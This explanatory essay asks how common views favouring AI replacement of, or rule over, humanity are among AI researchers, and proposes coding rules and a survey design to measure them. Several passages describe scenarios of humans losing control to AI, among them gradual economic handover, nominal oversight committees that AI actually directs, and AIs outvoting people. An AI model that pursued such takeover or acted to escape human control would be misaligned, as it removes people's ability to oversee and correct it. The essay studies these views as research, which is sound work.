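# Are views that favour AI over humanity common among AI researchers, or held by an influential few?

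## The question and the answers people have given

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that machines should one day replace humanity, or that humans should let machines decide the future of human society. Writers on the subject disagree about how many AI researchers hold these views and whether those who do have more influence over the technology than their numbers suggest.

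The claim to be tested comes from David A. Price, who published an essay in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 about people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", who do not mind the thought that AI might one day supplant human beings. "It is a niche position in the AI world but includes influential believers," he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price supported both parts of this claim with interviews. He asked Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, how common the idea was. Lanier told him that the number of believers "is small" but that they sit "in stations of great influence". Lanier also said that such sentiments were a staple of conversation wherever AI researchers got together. Either remark alone would give quite a different picture of the field, but both may well be true, since people discuss plenty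 of ideas they do not hold.

### The people and the views

There is no register of AI researchers, and the term covers several groups, so a claim about "AI researchers" can easily be true of one group and false of another. It can mean academics who publish on machine learning, scientists and engineers employed by companies, and, in looser use, the founders and executives who pay for the work and decide what to do with it. Price's examples include both Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

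Much of the argument concerns frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders speak openly about building superintelligence, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes as AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all domains.

The replacement view, or successionism, is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity even if humans die out. According to Price, its supporters argue roughly that consciousness might exist in silicon as well as in biology, that neither material gives a mind more worth, and that favouring humans is therefore a prejudice. If digital minds turn out to be better than ours, they conclude, we have no good reason to stand in their way. Some supporters go further and object to trying to give AI human values, because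 they expect AI to become morally superior to us.

Supporters of the handover view, or handoverism, think that people should survive but let AI decide the direction of their society. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, defends this view on the grounds that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, much smarter and better at making decisions, and better able to cope with the hard choices of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves very fast. The essay favours a handover to AIs that reflect philosophically, arguing that they have a better chance of answering moral questions correctly than humans who keep control and lock in their current values.

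Critics call both views "anti-human". Many of the people given that label reject it, and it blurs a difference between the views that matters a good deal when counting how many people hold each one.

### From Moravec to the handover dispute

The idea is older than today's AI industry. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set it out in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to surpass humans and take over from biological humanity, and he invited readers to think of the machines as descendants. He also described how people might move their own minds into machines, which would let them join the change rather than be left behind.

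In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as familiar sources of the techno-utopian dream. The essay quotes the scholar Robert Geraci on the "fantastic paradise" of robotics and AI that the two men imagined. Their books belong to the same line of thought as transhumanism, the belief that humanity should use technology to transcend itself. An online guide to these ideologies by the organisation Globaia dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, when Moravec's book was published.

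For a long time this was a subject for futurists, but over the past decade or so it has gained followers with money and scientific standing. In 2015, at Elon Musk's birthday party, Page argued that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and Sutton later told interviewers that he could accept the end of biological humanity. Supporters also began to organise. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella ran a symposium called "Worthy Successor" on the proposition that advanced AI should become so wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

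In 2026 the argument widened from AI replacing humans to humans handing control over to AI. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard that he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that people in technology circles most commonly picture a future in which humans give up their primacy in the world, but mostly leave that picture unspoken. In November Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported similar talk from her first three weeks in San Francisco. Later that month Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributed a version of the handover view to people inside Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge as "absurd".

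By December, part of the debate had shifted from who wants a handover to whether anyone has a way to avoid one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that most AI companies and their leaders know the public does not want a handover and have no better plan. The only alternative he considered no worse than a handover was not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, a researcher could sincerely say they dislike the handover view and still be working towards a handover. That makes it harder to infer researchers' beliefs from their behaviour, or vice versa.

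### Four possible answers

People who have written about the question give, or imply, four different answers.

One answer is that these views are common. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, comes close to saying so. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, and regards it as simply a name for Silicon Valley's dominant outlook. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres claims that most people who accept this outlook think "posthumanity" should supplant our biological species. This claim covers more than the view that AI should replace humanity, though. Torres adds that most of these people want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, for instance with uploaded minds, and that many of them reject the idea of AI as a separate heir. Silicon Valley is also a different population from AI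 researchers, many of whom work far from it.

The journalist Sigal Samuel made a more limited claim in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She had attended an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium alongside staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Samuel concluded that this "is not a fringe view". A guest list is weak evidence for that, because people go to hear ideas they doubt or oppose. One of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, said there that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. These events were also small. A WIRED report on Faggella's symposium, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, put attendance at about 100, in a field whose biggest conferences draw well over ten thousand people.

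Strong evidence that views favouring AI over humanity are common among AI researchers would have to come from a survey. The survey would need to draw on a defined list of researchers, get replies from enough of them, and ask whether they agree with a precise statement that is explicit about whether humans die out. A large share would then have to agree, in universities as well as in companies.

Price answers that the views are rare but held by powerful people, and others have reached the same conclusion in different ways. Globaia grants that many researchers have never heard of the ideologies in its guide; its claim is about "the people who set [the AI race's] goals and write its cheques". According to the summary in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the writer Jasmine Sun finds that a minority of the people she studies hold "successionist-lite" views, meaning that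 they are indifferent to whether humans or AIs run things, or even prefer AIs. She argues that because so few people can build frontier AI, their personal beliefs have unusual influence on decisions that might affect a whole civilisation.

This answer needs more evidence than the others. It is correct only if few researchers at large hold the view, the view is noticeably more common among those who control budgets, hiring and the release of new systems, and the believers in those positions make some decisions differently from people in the same jobs who do not hold it. Interviews such as Price's can suggest where to look, but they cannot provide these comparisons.

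Another possible answer is that the views are rare and matter little. Few people defend it in print. Landymore argued for alarm in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but he also gave part of the case for this answer when he noted that Sutton, though a revered scientist, does not make the decisions at a big technology firm or design its models.

Ball's lecture contains a better argument for this answer, although he did not offer it as one. Suppose that AI systems can do nearly everything a company does, and do it better than people. Human managers then only slow the company down, so competition gives its owners, and those of rival firms, a reason to hand over control. If this happens across the economy, people lose effective authority over commerce, and then over much else, even though each decision to delegate looked sensible at the time. Ball's point was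 that this can happen without anyone wanting human disempowerment. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon said something similar in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, arguing that whatever goal an organisation starts with, it ends up bringing about the machine future faster. On this account, researchers' beliefs explain little. If companies whose leaders hold the replacement or handover view behave much like companies whose leaders reject it, that would count in favour of this answer.

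Teslo's essay suggests a fourth possibility, that one view is common and the other is not. She wrote that successionism does not seem popular or common, and that most people she has met want humanity to survive. But the handover view struck her as "alarmingly common", even among people who devote their careers to keeping humanity alive. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the handover view mainstream among effective altruists, a movement with many members in AI safety, and credits Teslo with an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. That estimate is an impression that was not based on a sample, and the AI safety community, which studies how to prevent harm from AI, is only one part of the field.

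Teslo opens with an anecdote about an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other way for things to go. It is unclear whether he holds the handover view. Ball would put him among the resigned. Ball describes a consensus that humans will lose their primacy; some who share it think the result good, and others cannot think of an alternative. A survey could establish that the two views differ in popularity only if it put both to the same people and distinguished those who expect an outcome from those who would accept it and those who want it.

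The fourth answer can also be combined with the others. The handover view might be common while the replacement view is rare and held mostly by a few powerful people. Teslo and Price would then both be right.

### Headcount and influence

Counting each researcher once shows how common a view is. Measuring its holders' influence first requires a definition of influence, perhaps control of money, of hiring, or of what other scientists read. A rare view can have influential holders, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine two fields, each with 1,000 researchers of whom 30 hold the replacement view. In one, all 30 are first-year doctoral students, while in the other they include the heads of three of the five largest laboratories. The share is 3% in both fields, but any danger would clearly differ. A third field might have 400 believers, none of whom has a say in what gets built.

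Price's sentence is weaker than it first appears, because it could be true even if influence and belief were unrelated. Suppose that 3% of famous people and 3% of everyone else hold the view. A list of the 200 best-known figures in AI would then contain about six believers, and a journalist could name all six and truthfully report that this niche position has influential supporters. To test the more interesting claim, that believers are more common among the powerful than among the rest, one needs the rates for both groups.

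Famous quotations don't show how common these views are, either among AI researchers in general or among the most influential ones. Reporters choose quotations that are startling, so they are less likely to quote a laboratory head who wants humanity to continue. The quotations also conflict. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that the light of human consciousness could go on without "meat humans", and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists, replied that Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future". Bengio's standing in the field is at least equal to Sutton's, so a tally of eminent names would come out about even, and it would still leave out the thousands of researchers whom nobody has asked.

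Some quotations leave the speaker's view unclear. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) noted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species. Musk did not say in the post whether humans would still exist afterwards, so we cannot tell from it whether to count him among the people who hold the replacement view.

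## Deciding which views to count

Some speakers praise a future without saying whether there will be people in it, and others describe a future in detail without saying whether they would welcome it. Anyone counting the people who favour AI over humanity has to find out which outcome each person has in mind and what they think of it.

Researchers who classify statements usually give them to two coders, who sort each statement by the same written rules without consulting each other. If the coders often disagree, the rules are too vague, and the final percentage depends partly on who did the sorting. The label "favours AI over humanity" is too vague in this way. One coder would apply it to anyone who wants AI to run the economy, and another would apply it only to people who would be glad to see humanity end.

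### Outcomes and attitudes

The futures that people describe in this debate mostly fall into four types:

- Replacement: no humans remain, and AI systems that people built from scratch carry on.
- Transformation: people turn themselves into digital beings, for instance by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Biological humans become few or disappear.
- AI rule: biological humans live on, but AI decides the direction of their society.
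- Delegation: AI does particular jobs, while people set the aims and can take the jobs back.

Delegating decisions to AI is easily confused with AI rule. Mills reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to AI. Mowshowitz replied in *Being Against Handoverism* that of course AIs would get some, since his own coding assistant was making decisions at that moment. When Amodei rejected the charge, he also distinguished AI running the world from AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Almost everyone who works on AI wants some kind of delegation, so a survey question about "handing decisions to AI" would find a large majority in favour but would not measure support for AI rule.

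The three attitudes need equally firm definitions. A forecast is a belief that an outcome will happen, or will happen unless somebody stops it. Acceptance is willingness to let it happen when people could prevent it. Preference means ranking it above an alternative, which the coder has to identify. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that AI rule was not his preferred outcome also said it was still much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. He therefore prefers AI rule to extinction, but nearly anybody would, so that comparison doesn't help identify who favours AI over humanity.

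The coders should compare every view with the same future, one in which people survive, remain biological and govern themselves tolerably well. The employee seems to rank AI rule below that, so a coder would record that he forecasts AI rule, but not that he prefers it. We don't know whether he accepts AI rule, because he believed that nobody could stop superintelligence. Asking him what he would do if people could stop it would have settled this.

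Forecasts should not be counted as support, because many of the people who expect AI to take over are trying to prevent it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control of AI but, according to Mowshowitz, thinks that on the current path they will quickly lose it. A person can also want an outcome that they think will never happen. A coder should therefore record whether the speaker expects the outcome and, separately, whether the speaker accepts or prefers it.

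Coders should also not treat a person's job as evidence of their views. Someone who builds powerful AI while expecting it to take over may be content with that, may hope to make the takeover less bad, or may do the job for the salary.

### What the published definitions include

Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who named successionism, defined it as "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". By this he meant both foreseeing that these machines would lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it. His fear resembles Ball's account of gradual delegation, except that it ends with an economy that no longer keeps people alive. Critch included mere acceptance in his definition because this can happen as long as some people with growing economic power do not mind it.

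His definition is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only people who foresee extinction within our lifetimes. On a literal reading, someone who would be delighted for AI to replace humanity in 500 years is not a successionist. A coder who wants to know what people value should drop the time limit and record expected dates separately.

Samuel's definition in Vox, which Torres quotes, is stricter than Critch's. Her successionists think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and that we should hand over the world to it, even if we go extinct as a result. A researcher who is merely indifferent to the end of humanity fits Critch's definition but not Samuel's, because hers requires wanting the handover. Her definition also includes a reason, the belief that AIs could become our moral superiors. Someone who wants machines to replace us because people are cruel to animals wants the same outcome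 for a different reason. It is better to define a view by what its holders want and record their reasons separately.

Torres objects to the word "successionism", arguing that readers who hear only about people who want AI to displace us will overlook a larger group in Silicon Valley, the people who want to become posthumans themselves. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

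This is a good reason to give transformation its own category, but Torres goes further. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and biological humans stay, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans replace biological humans entirely. (Torres's "replacement view" is wider than the one defined in the previous section because it includes replacement by posthumans as well as by AI.) Torres argues that coexistence is implausible because biological humans would be useless to the posthumans in charge and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted, so they would soon die out.

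A count of views should record what people want, and people often back policies whose likely results they would hate. Coexistence with AI may lead to human extinction, but a coder who classified views by that prediction would have to record every supporter of coexistence as a supporter of extinction, including those who say they want the opposite.

Definitions of the handover view vary too. Parekh's *AI* (2026), the last of three newsletter essays on handoverism, describes it as the view that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Because this definition includes "will", anyone who expects a handover counts as a supporter, even if they don't want one.

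A hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers shows how much the choice of definition matters. Ten want AI to take over the world even if humans die out. Another 40 do not want that but would accept it. Fifty want everyone to become digital, with no biological humans left, and 100 want people to live on under AI rule. Another 200 expect AI rule but dislike the idea, and the other 600 hold none of these views.

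| Definition | Who counts | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's successionism | People who want AI to take over even if humans die out | 10 |
| Critch's successionism | Those 10 and the 40 who would accept it, if they expect it in our lifetimes | Up to 50 |
| Torres's pro-extinctionism | People who want AI or digital posthumans to replace our species | 60 |
| Handover view | People who want humans to live on under AI rule | 100 |
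| Parekh's handoverism | Those 100 and the 200 who expect AI rule and dislike it | At least 300 |

With these invented numbers, the share of "anti-human" researchers in a headline could be 1% or 30%, depending only on which views are counted.

### Where delegation becomes handover

The line between delegation and AI rule is the hardest to draw. In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complains that critics confuse handoverism with "true successionism", by which he means the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or trample on their interests. He uses "handoverist" for someone who puts human interests first and thinks those interests may be best served by having aligned AIs, which reliably pursue the goals people intend, in positions of control. He finds this view plausible and sets out five versions, from weakest to strongest.

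He calls the weakest "Kemalist AI", alluding to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. The name suggests AI forces that leave ordinary government to people but stop anyone who tries to seize power illegally. The view starts from a worry about coups. Officials in a democracy who want to be tyrants fail because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight for them, and both can refuse. Once AI has replaced them, whoever commands the machines needs nobody's consent. Alexander argues that giving everyone a share in the AI economy would not help, because an army still has to take orders from someone. A president with an AI army could stage a coup whenever he liked and, with advanced enough technology, might rule forever.

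The other end of the range is full rule by AI. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) credits Alexander with raising the possibility of handing all of government to an AI once it is capable enough. The AI would both make the decisions and see that they are carried out.

Other writers have described arrangements between these two. Forethought's essay in favour of handover suggests giving AIs basic political rights. Humans and AIs would share power at first, but AIs are easy to copy, so if each had a vote they could soon outvote everybody else. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay on reducing the risks of advanced AI, uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions.

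*Types of Handoff to AIs* illustrates "decision-handoff" with a case from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of the next few years. In the forecast, by July 2028 an army of superintelligences works for the United States under instructions to obey a human Oversight Committee. People are formally still in charge, but the AI makes nearly all the important decisions. The essay compares this to a programmer who gives an AI a general goal and then presses a key to accept each suggestion unless it is obviously mad.

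These cases suggest that a coder should record AI rule if the speaker describes a society in which AI makes the final decisions on most of the big questions, such as war, law and the distribution of wealth, and people could not in practice overrule it or take those decisions back. The words "in practice" mean that the Oversight Committee case counts as AI rule. They also cover a slower handover, raised in a reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, in which human institutions could survive on paper while the people in them lose the skills they would need to take back control. For example, a parliament whose members no longer know how to write a budget could not in practice overrule the AI that writes it.

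This criterion is broader than Williams's definition, which involves an all-powerful AI with ultimate control over our species. Under his definition, a coder might leave out a person who wants thousands of separate AI judges and legislators with no single ruler above them. People in that society would have no more say than they would under one machine, so this view counts as support for AI rule. Wanting the managers of an AI company to govern the world through obedient AI doesn't count, because that would be rule by a few people.

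Kemalist AI is a borderline case. People would make nearly all the decisions, but the machines would make the final decision on who may hold power, and if they controlled the weapons, nobody could overrule them. A coder who agreed with the jurist Carl Schmitt that the true sovereign is whoever decides on the emergency would call this AI rule, while another would call it a very secure constitution. Because careful coders could disagree about this, it should have its own category, "AI guardian", which is left out of the handover total. Alexander counts it as a version of handover, so a survey using his definition would find more supporters.

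### Testing the scheme

Six invented statements show how the rules work:

1. "I'd rather people stayed in charge, but competition will take that choice away, so I'm trying to make the AI that takes over a kind one." This is a forecast of AI rule. Planning for an outcome is different from approving of it, and the speaker has said what they would rather have.
2. "If we fade out and something wiser takes our place, I can live with that." The speaker accepts replacement. They hold the replacement view, although they are not asking for it to happen.
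3. "I want my grandchildren to be software, as long as they're still my grandchildren." This is a preference for transformation. Torres would be likely to count it and Samuel would not.
4. "A wise AI should have the last word on everything governments now decide, because people would be safer." The speaker prefers AI rule and holds the handover view.
5. "AI should run the power grid, and ministers should be able to switch it off." This is a preference for delegation, and it belongs in neither total.
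6. "Intelligence should spread through the galaxy, whatever it is made of." The speaker clearly wants something, but there may or may not be people in it. The outcome is unclear, and the coder should leave it that way.

Two coders will often classify the sixth statement differently if they give in to the temptation to guess from what else the speaker has said or who the speaker's friends are.

Answers to thought experiments are harder to classify. Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have children, and the last people live long, comfortable lives and leave the world to conscious, happy AIs. Nobody has been killed or oppressed, so someone who thinks this would be fine is not a "true successionist" in Alexander's sense. But they do hold the replacement view, that it is acceptable for AI to succeed a humanity that has died out.

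The case also shows a weakness in the definition of acceptance. Many people would say that extinction would be a terrible loss, but that nobody may force others to have children. They plainly don't think extinction is all right, but they would let it happen because they object to the means of preventing it. The coders therefore need a narrower test of whether the speaker would let the outcome happen even if there were a decent way to prevent it, such as persuading people to change their minds. By this test, someone who would campaign for people to have more babies does not accept replacement.

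Suppose doctors learn to replace damaged brain cells with artificial ones. People have their brains replaced gradually, and after a century everyone runs on computers and remembers being a child. Whether humanity has died out depends on whether an upload is the same person or only a copy. Philosophers have not settled that question, but two coders can classify the outcome by origin. Each of these beings began as a particular human, so the outcome counts as transformation, whatever the coders think about personal identity.

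The rule works less well if the uploads keep editing themselves until nothing in them resembles a person. This still counts as transformation because the uploads were once human, but a speaker who is happy with it may care very little about the link to humanity. An interviewer can follow up by asking whether it would matter if AIs that had never been human existed instead of the uploads. If the speaker says no, the coder should record acceptance of replacement as well.

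Once both coders have finished, someone has to measure how far they agree, and for a rare view the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose that each coder finds the replacement view in 30 of 1,000 statements, but only 15 of these are the same statements. They agree on 970 out of 1,000, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked 3% of the statements at random would agree about 94.2% of the time, because they would both leave most of them out. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

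kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the coders' agreement is (0.970 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each coder picked out half of the statements that the other did. An honest report would include both the 1.5% of statements in which both coders found the view and the 4.5% in which at least one did.

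### Reasons, and the dispute over "anti-human"

The usual argument for the replacement view is that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of. According to Samuel, Faggella illustrated this to an audience in New York by comparing consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now. If AI could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine, he saw no reason to stop it. Others add that our descendants 10,000 years from now will be so unlike us that we have no more reason to feel loyal to them than to AIs. Opponents reply that we don't value our children as containers for good experiences, and that no parent would swap a child for a happier one.

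Supporters of handover mostly argue from human interests. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says nationalists see the state as expressing the life of a people, so it matters to them that the ruler is one of that people, while liberals think the state is there to provide services such as public order and redistribution. We will let robots collect rubbish if they do it more safely and cleanly than people, and Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently if AI can do their jobs better.

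The weak point of this argument is that it treats government as a service. Many people think a society should make its own decisions even if somebody else would make better ones, which is also Amodei's objection to autocracy. Forethought's essay responds to the complaint that a handover would take away people's say by arguing that the default course of events would disenfranchise far more beings, because there may one day be vast numbers of digital minds with no political rights. This answer will persuade only readers who already think that digital minds might deserve a vote.

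Redwood Research makes a more practical case for deferring to AIs. It argues that as AI systems improve, keeping decisions away from them has greater drawbacks and becomes less feasible, and that beyond some level of capability people can no longer control them. It concludes that people should choose carefully when and how to defer. Someone can accept this whole argument and still wish there were another way, so a coder should not treat agreement with it as a preference for AI rule.

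Both groups reject the label "anti-human". Alexander objects that critics treat people like him as fellow travellers of true successionists, when the whole point of his proposal is to serve people. Supporters of replacement can say that they admire what is best in humanity and want it to outlast our species, much as parents hope their children will do better than they did.

Critics reply that if everyone is dead, it hardly matters how much their successors' designers admired them. Some of these people do sound anti-human. Critch wrote that many of his colleagues in AI had told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive. But contempt is a reason for holding a view, and someone who doesn't feel it can want the same outcome because they have high hopes for what comes next. It would be useful to know how many researchers feel contempt for people, but that should be counted separately.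 The label "anti-human" is also useless in a questionnaire, because hardly anyone will say they are against humanity.

### The coding table

The coders should apply the table below separately to each outcome a speaker describes, since one statement can contain several. For example, a person might want everyone to upload their minds and then live under AI rule. "Forecast only" means the speaker expects the outcome but neither accepts nor prefers it.

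The replacement view includes people who merely find replacement acceptable, but the handover view, which is about what people should do, excludes those who would accept AI rule without wanting it. So if 5% of researchers accept or prefer replacement and 5% prefer AI rule, the two views are not equally popular. The table lists the excluded group separately so that readers can add it to the handover figure before comparing the two views.

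| Outcome | How to recognise it | Forecast only | Acceptance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No humans remain; AI built from scratch carries on | Not counted | Replacement view | Replacement view |
| Transformation | Beings that began as particular humans carry on in digital form | Not counted | Reported separately | Reported separately |
| AI rule | Humans live on; AI has the final say on most big questions, and people cannot in practice take it back | Not counted | Reported separately, as acceptance of AI rule | Handover view |
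| AI guardian | People govern, but AI has the last word on one matter, such as preventing coups | Not counted | Reported separately | Reported separately |
| Delegation | AI does particular jobs; people set the aims and can take the jobs back | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Unclear | The words fit more than one outcome and the speaker has not said which | Not counted | Reported as unclear | Reported as unclear |

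## Designing a survey that can find a rare view

If 3% of AI researchers hold the replacement view, a survey of 1,500 of them should reach about 45 who do. Small faults that would hardly matter in a poll about a popular opinion can double that number or reduce it to almost nothing. Fifty enthusiasts who heard about the survey from friends, or 50 bored people who tick "yes" to everything, would be enough to double it. A rare view therefore makes it harder to choose the population, the list of people to invite, the wording, the privacy protections and the sample size.

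### Population and sampling frame

A single percentage for "AI researchers" could hide a big difference between groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress could become explosive. The two groups may well also differ about AI replacing or ruling humans. A survey would do better to define two populations, such as people who have recently published at a major AI conference and technical staff at named frontier laboratories, and report a figure for each. Founders and chief executives are so few that they need a separate list.

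The survey next needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which it chooses whom to invite. AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, has a good one for the first population. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six leading AI publication venues. Anyone can check who belongs on such a list, and the organisers cannot hand-pick the people on it. But it leaves out laboratory staff who never publish. No public list of them exists, so a survey team would have to compile one from the credits of technical reports and from professional profiles, then estimate how many people it had missed.

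A survey of AI experts will probably include very few staff from frontier AI companies unless it samples them from a separate list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a panel of 272 experts, of whom 227 gave their type of employer, and nine of those worked at a frontier AI company. If 3% of all such staff held the replacement view, a random sample of nine would include no one who held it about 76% of the time. Even if the true share were 28%, the sample would still include none 5% of the time.

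The worst sampling frame is whoever turns up to an event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 who filled in questionnaires both before and after the event. One question, adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asked how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

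Kestin and Soares suggest several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and most of them were not AI researchers. For the Harvard question, they also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which the researchers did not. The audience picked one of seven ranges, whereas the researchers typed in a number. AI had also advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell from these figures how much each reason contributed.

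The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The earlier surveys used exactly the same words, so wording can't explain the differences. Time may explain some of them, but a gap of more than 50 points at one university probably has a lot to do with who came to the talk.

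A poll at one of Faggella's "Worthy Successor" events would have the same fault, however carefully he worded it. Its timing would also matter. At Harvard, the median rose to the 60–80% range after an hour of talk and discussion, so respondents should complete a survey before anyone argues for either side.

### People who do not answer

Inviting people from a fixed list prevents enthusiasts from adding themselves, but everyone on the list can still decline. Suppose 10% of them answer, and 3% of those agree with a statement of the replacement view. We then know that 0.3% of the people on the list agree, and we know nothing about the 90% who kept silent. If none of the silent people agree, the true share is 0.3%. If they all agree, it is 90.3%. In general,

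lowest possible share = r × y

highest possible share = r × y + (1 − r)

where r is the response rate and y is the share of respondents who agree. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% of the people it contacted took part, and at that rate the same 3% would be compatible with anything from about 0.5% to 85.5%. Even with a response rate of 60%, which would be superb, the range runs from 1.8% to 41.8%. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reproduce a letter that they sent more than a decade ago to the 100 most-cited people in the field. It warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered.

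A true share of 90.3% is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about nonrespondents. It is more useful to calculate how much they would have to differ from respondents to produce a given share. For the true share to reach 10%, about 10.8% of nonrespondents would have to agree, 3.6 times the rate among respondents.

It is hard to guess even the direction of the error caused by who chooses to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field, while critics of AI Impacts have worried that its surveys attract too many who fear AI. People who hold the replacement view might be eager to answer a questionnaire about it, or they might decline because their employer would object to seeing their answers in a newspaper.

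One way to make a large error less likely is to keep the invitation vague. AI Impacts described its survey's topic as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered at least one question got to the end, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. That figure leaves out people who never opened the survey.

The survey team can also compare respondents with everyone else on the list. AI Impacts found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. A team can correct for that by giving women's answers more weight, but this assumes that the women who answered think like the women who did not. If researchers who favour AI over humanity are less likely to respond than others of the same sex, country and employer, the weighted results will still undercount them.

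A third check is to exclude the people most likely to have responded because of the topic. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, their median estimate of the risk was the same 5%. That is good evidence for a median, which a few dozen extra enthusiasts would hardly change, but they could greatly change the percentage who hold a rare view. If 45 of 1,500 respondents hold the replacement view and another 45 who hold it join because a friend told them to look out for the invitation, the result rises from 3% to 5.8%.

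The range itself narrows only if the team goes back to the people who did not answer. Suppose the team picks 400 of them at random, offers each a few hundred dollars, telephones them, and gets 280 to reply. Those 280 stand for 70% of the silent group, or 63% of the whole list, which leaves 27% unknown. If 3% of them agree too, the range shrinks to between 2.2% and 29.2%, before allowing for sampling error in such a small follow-up. That is still wide, but less than a third of the former width. AI Impacts says it could learn more about non-response bias by paying some people much more than its usual $50. The extra payments should go to people chosen at random, so that the team can see whether those who need more persuading give different answers.

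### Three questions

The wording should follow the definitions of forecast, acceptance and preference. For the replacement view, the respondent could first read a short description: "At some time in the future, no humans are alive. AI systems that people built from scratch carry on without them." Three questions would follow:

1. Forecast: "How likely do you think it is that this will happen? Please give a number from 0 to 100%."
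2. Acceptance: "Suppose this were going to happen, and people had a decent way to prevent it. Should they prevent it or let it happen?"
3. Preference: "Now imagine a future in which people survive, remain biological and govern themselves tolerably well. Would you rather see that future or the one described above?"

The second and third questions also need a "don't know" option, and the third needs "both equally good". Someone who answers "80%", "prevent it" and "the future with people" expects replacement but does not support it. Someone who answers "5%", "let it happen" and "the future with people" does hold the replacement view, even though they find replacement unlikely and think the future with people is better.

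The same people should then answer the same three questions about AI rule, described this way: "Humans live on, but AI makes the final decisions on most big questions, such as war, law and the distribution of wealth. People could not in practice overrule it or take those decisions back." Half of them should get this set first, in case the order affects the answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would properly test Teslo's impression that the handover view is common and successionism is not.

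The descriptions deliberately leave out whether the AIs are conscious or kind. Many supporters would welcome only a successor that is both, and some respondents will assume the AIs are, while others imagine a mindless machine. A follow-up question should ask respondents what kind of AI they had in mind. Before the survey goes out, a few researchers should take it while explaining aloud what they think each question means, as AI Impacts' test respondents do.

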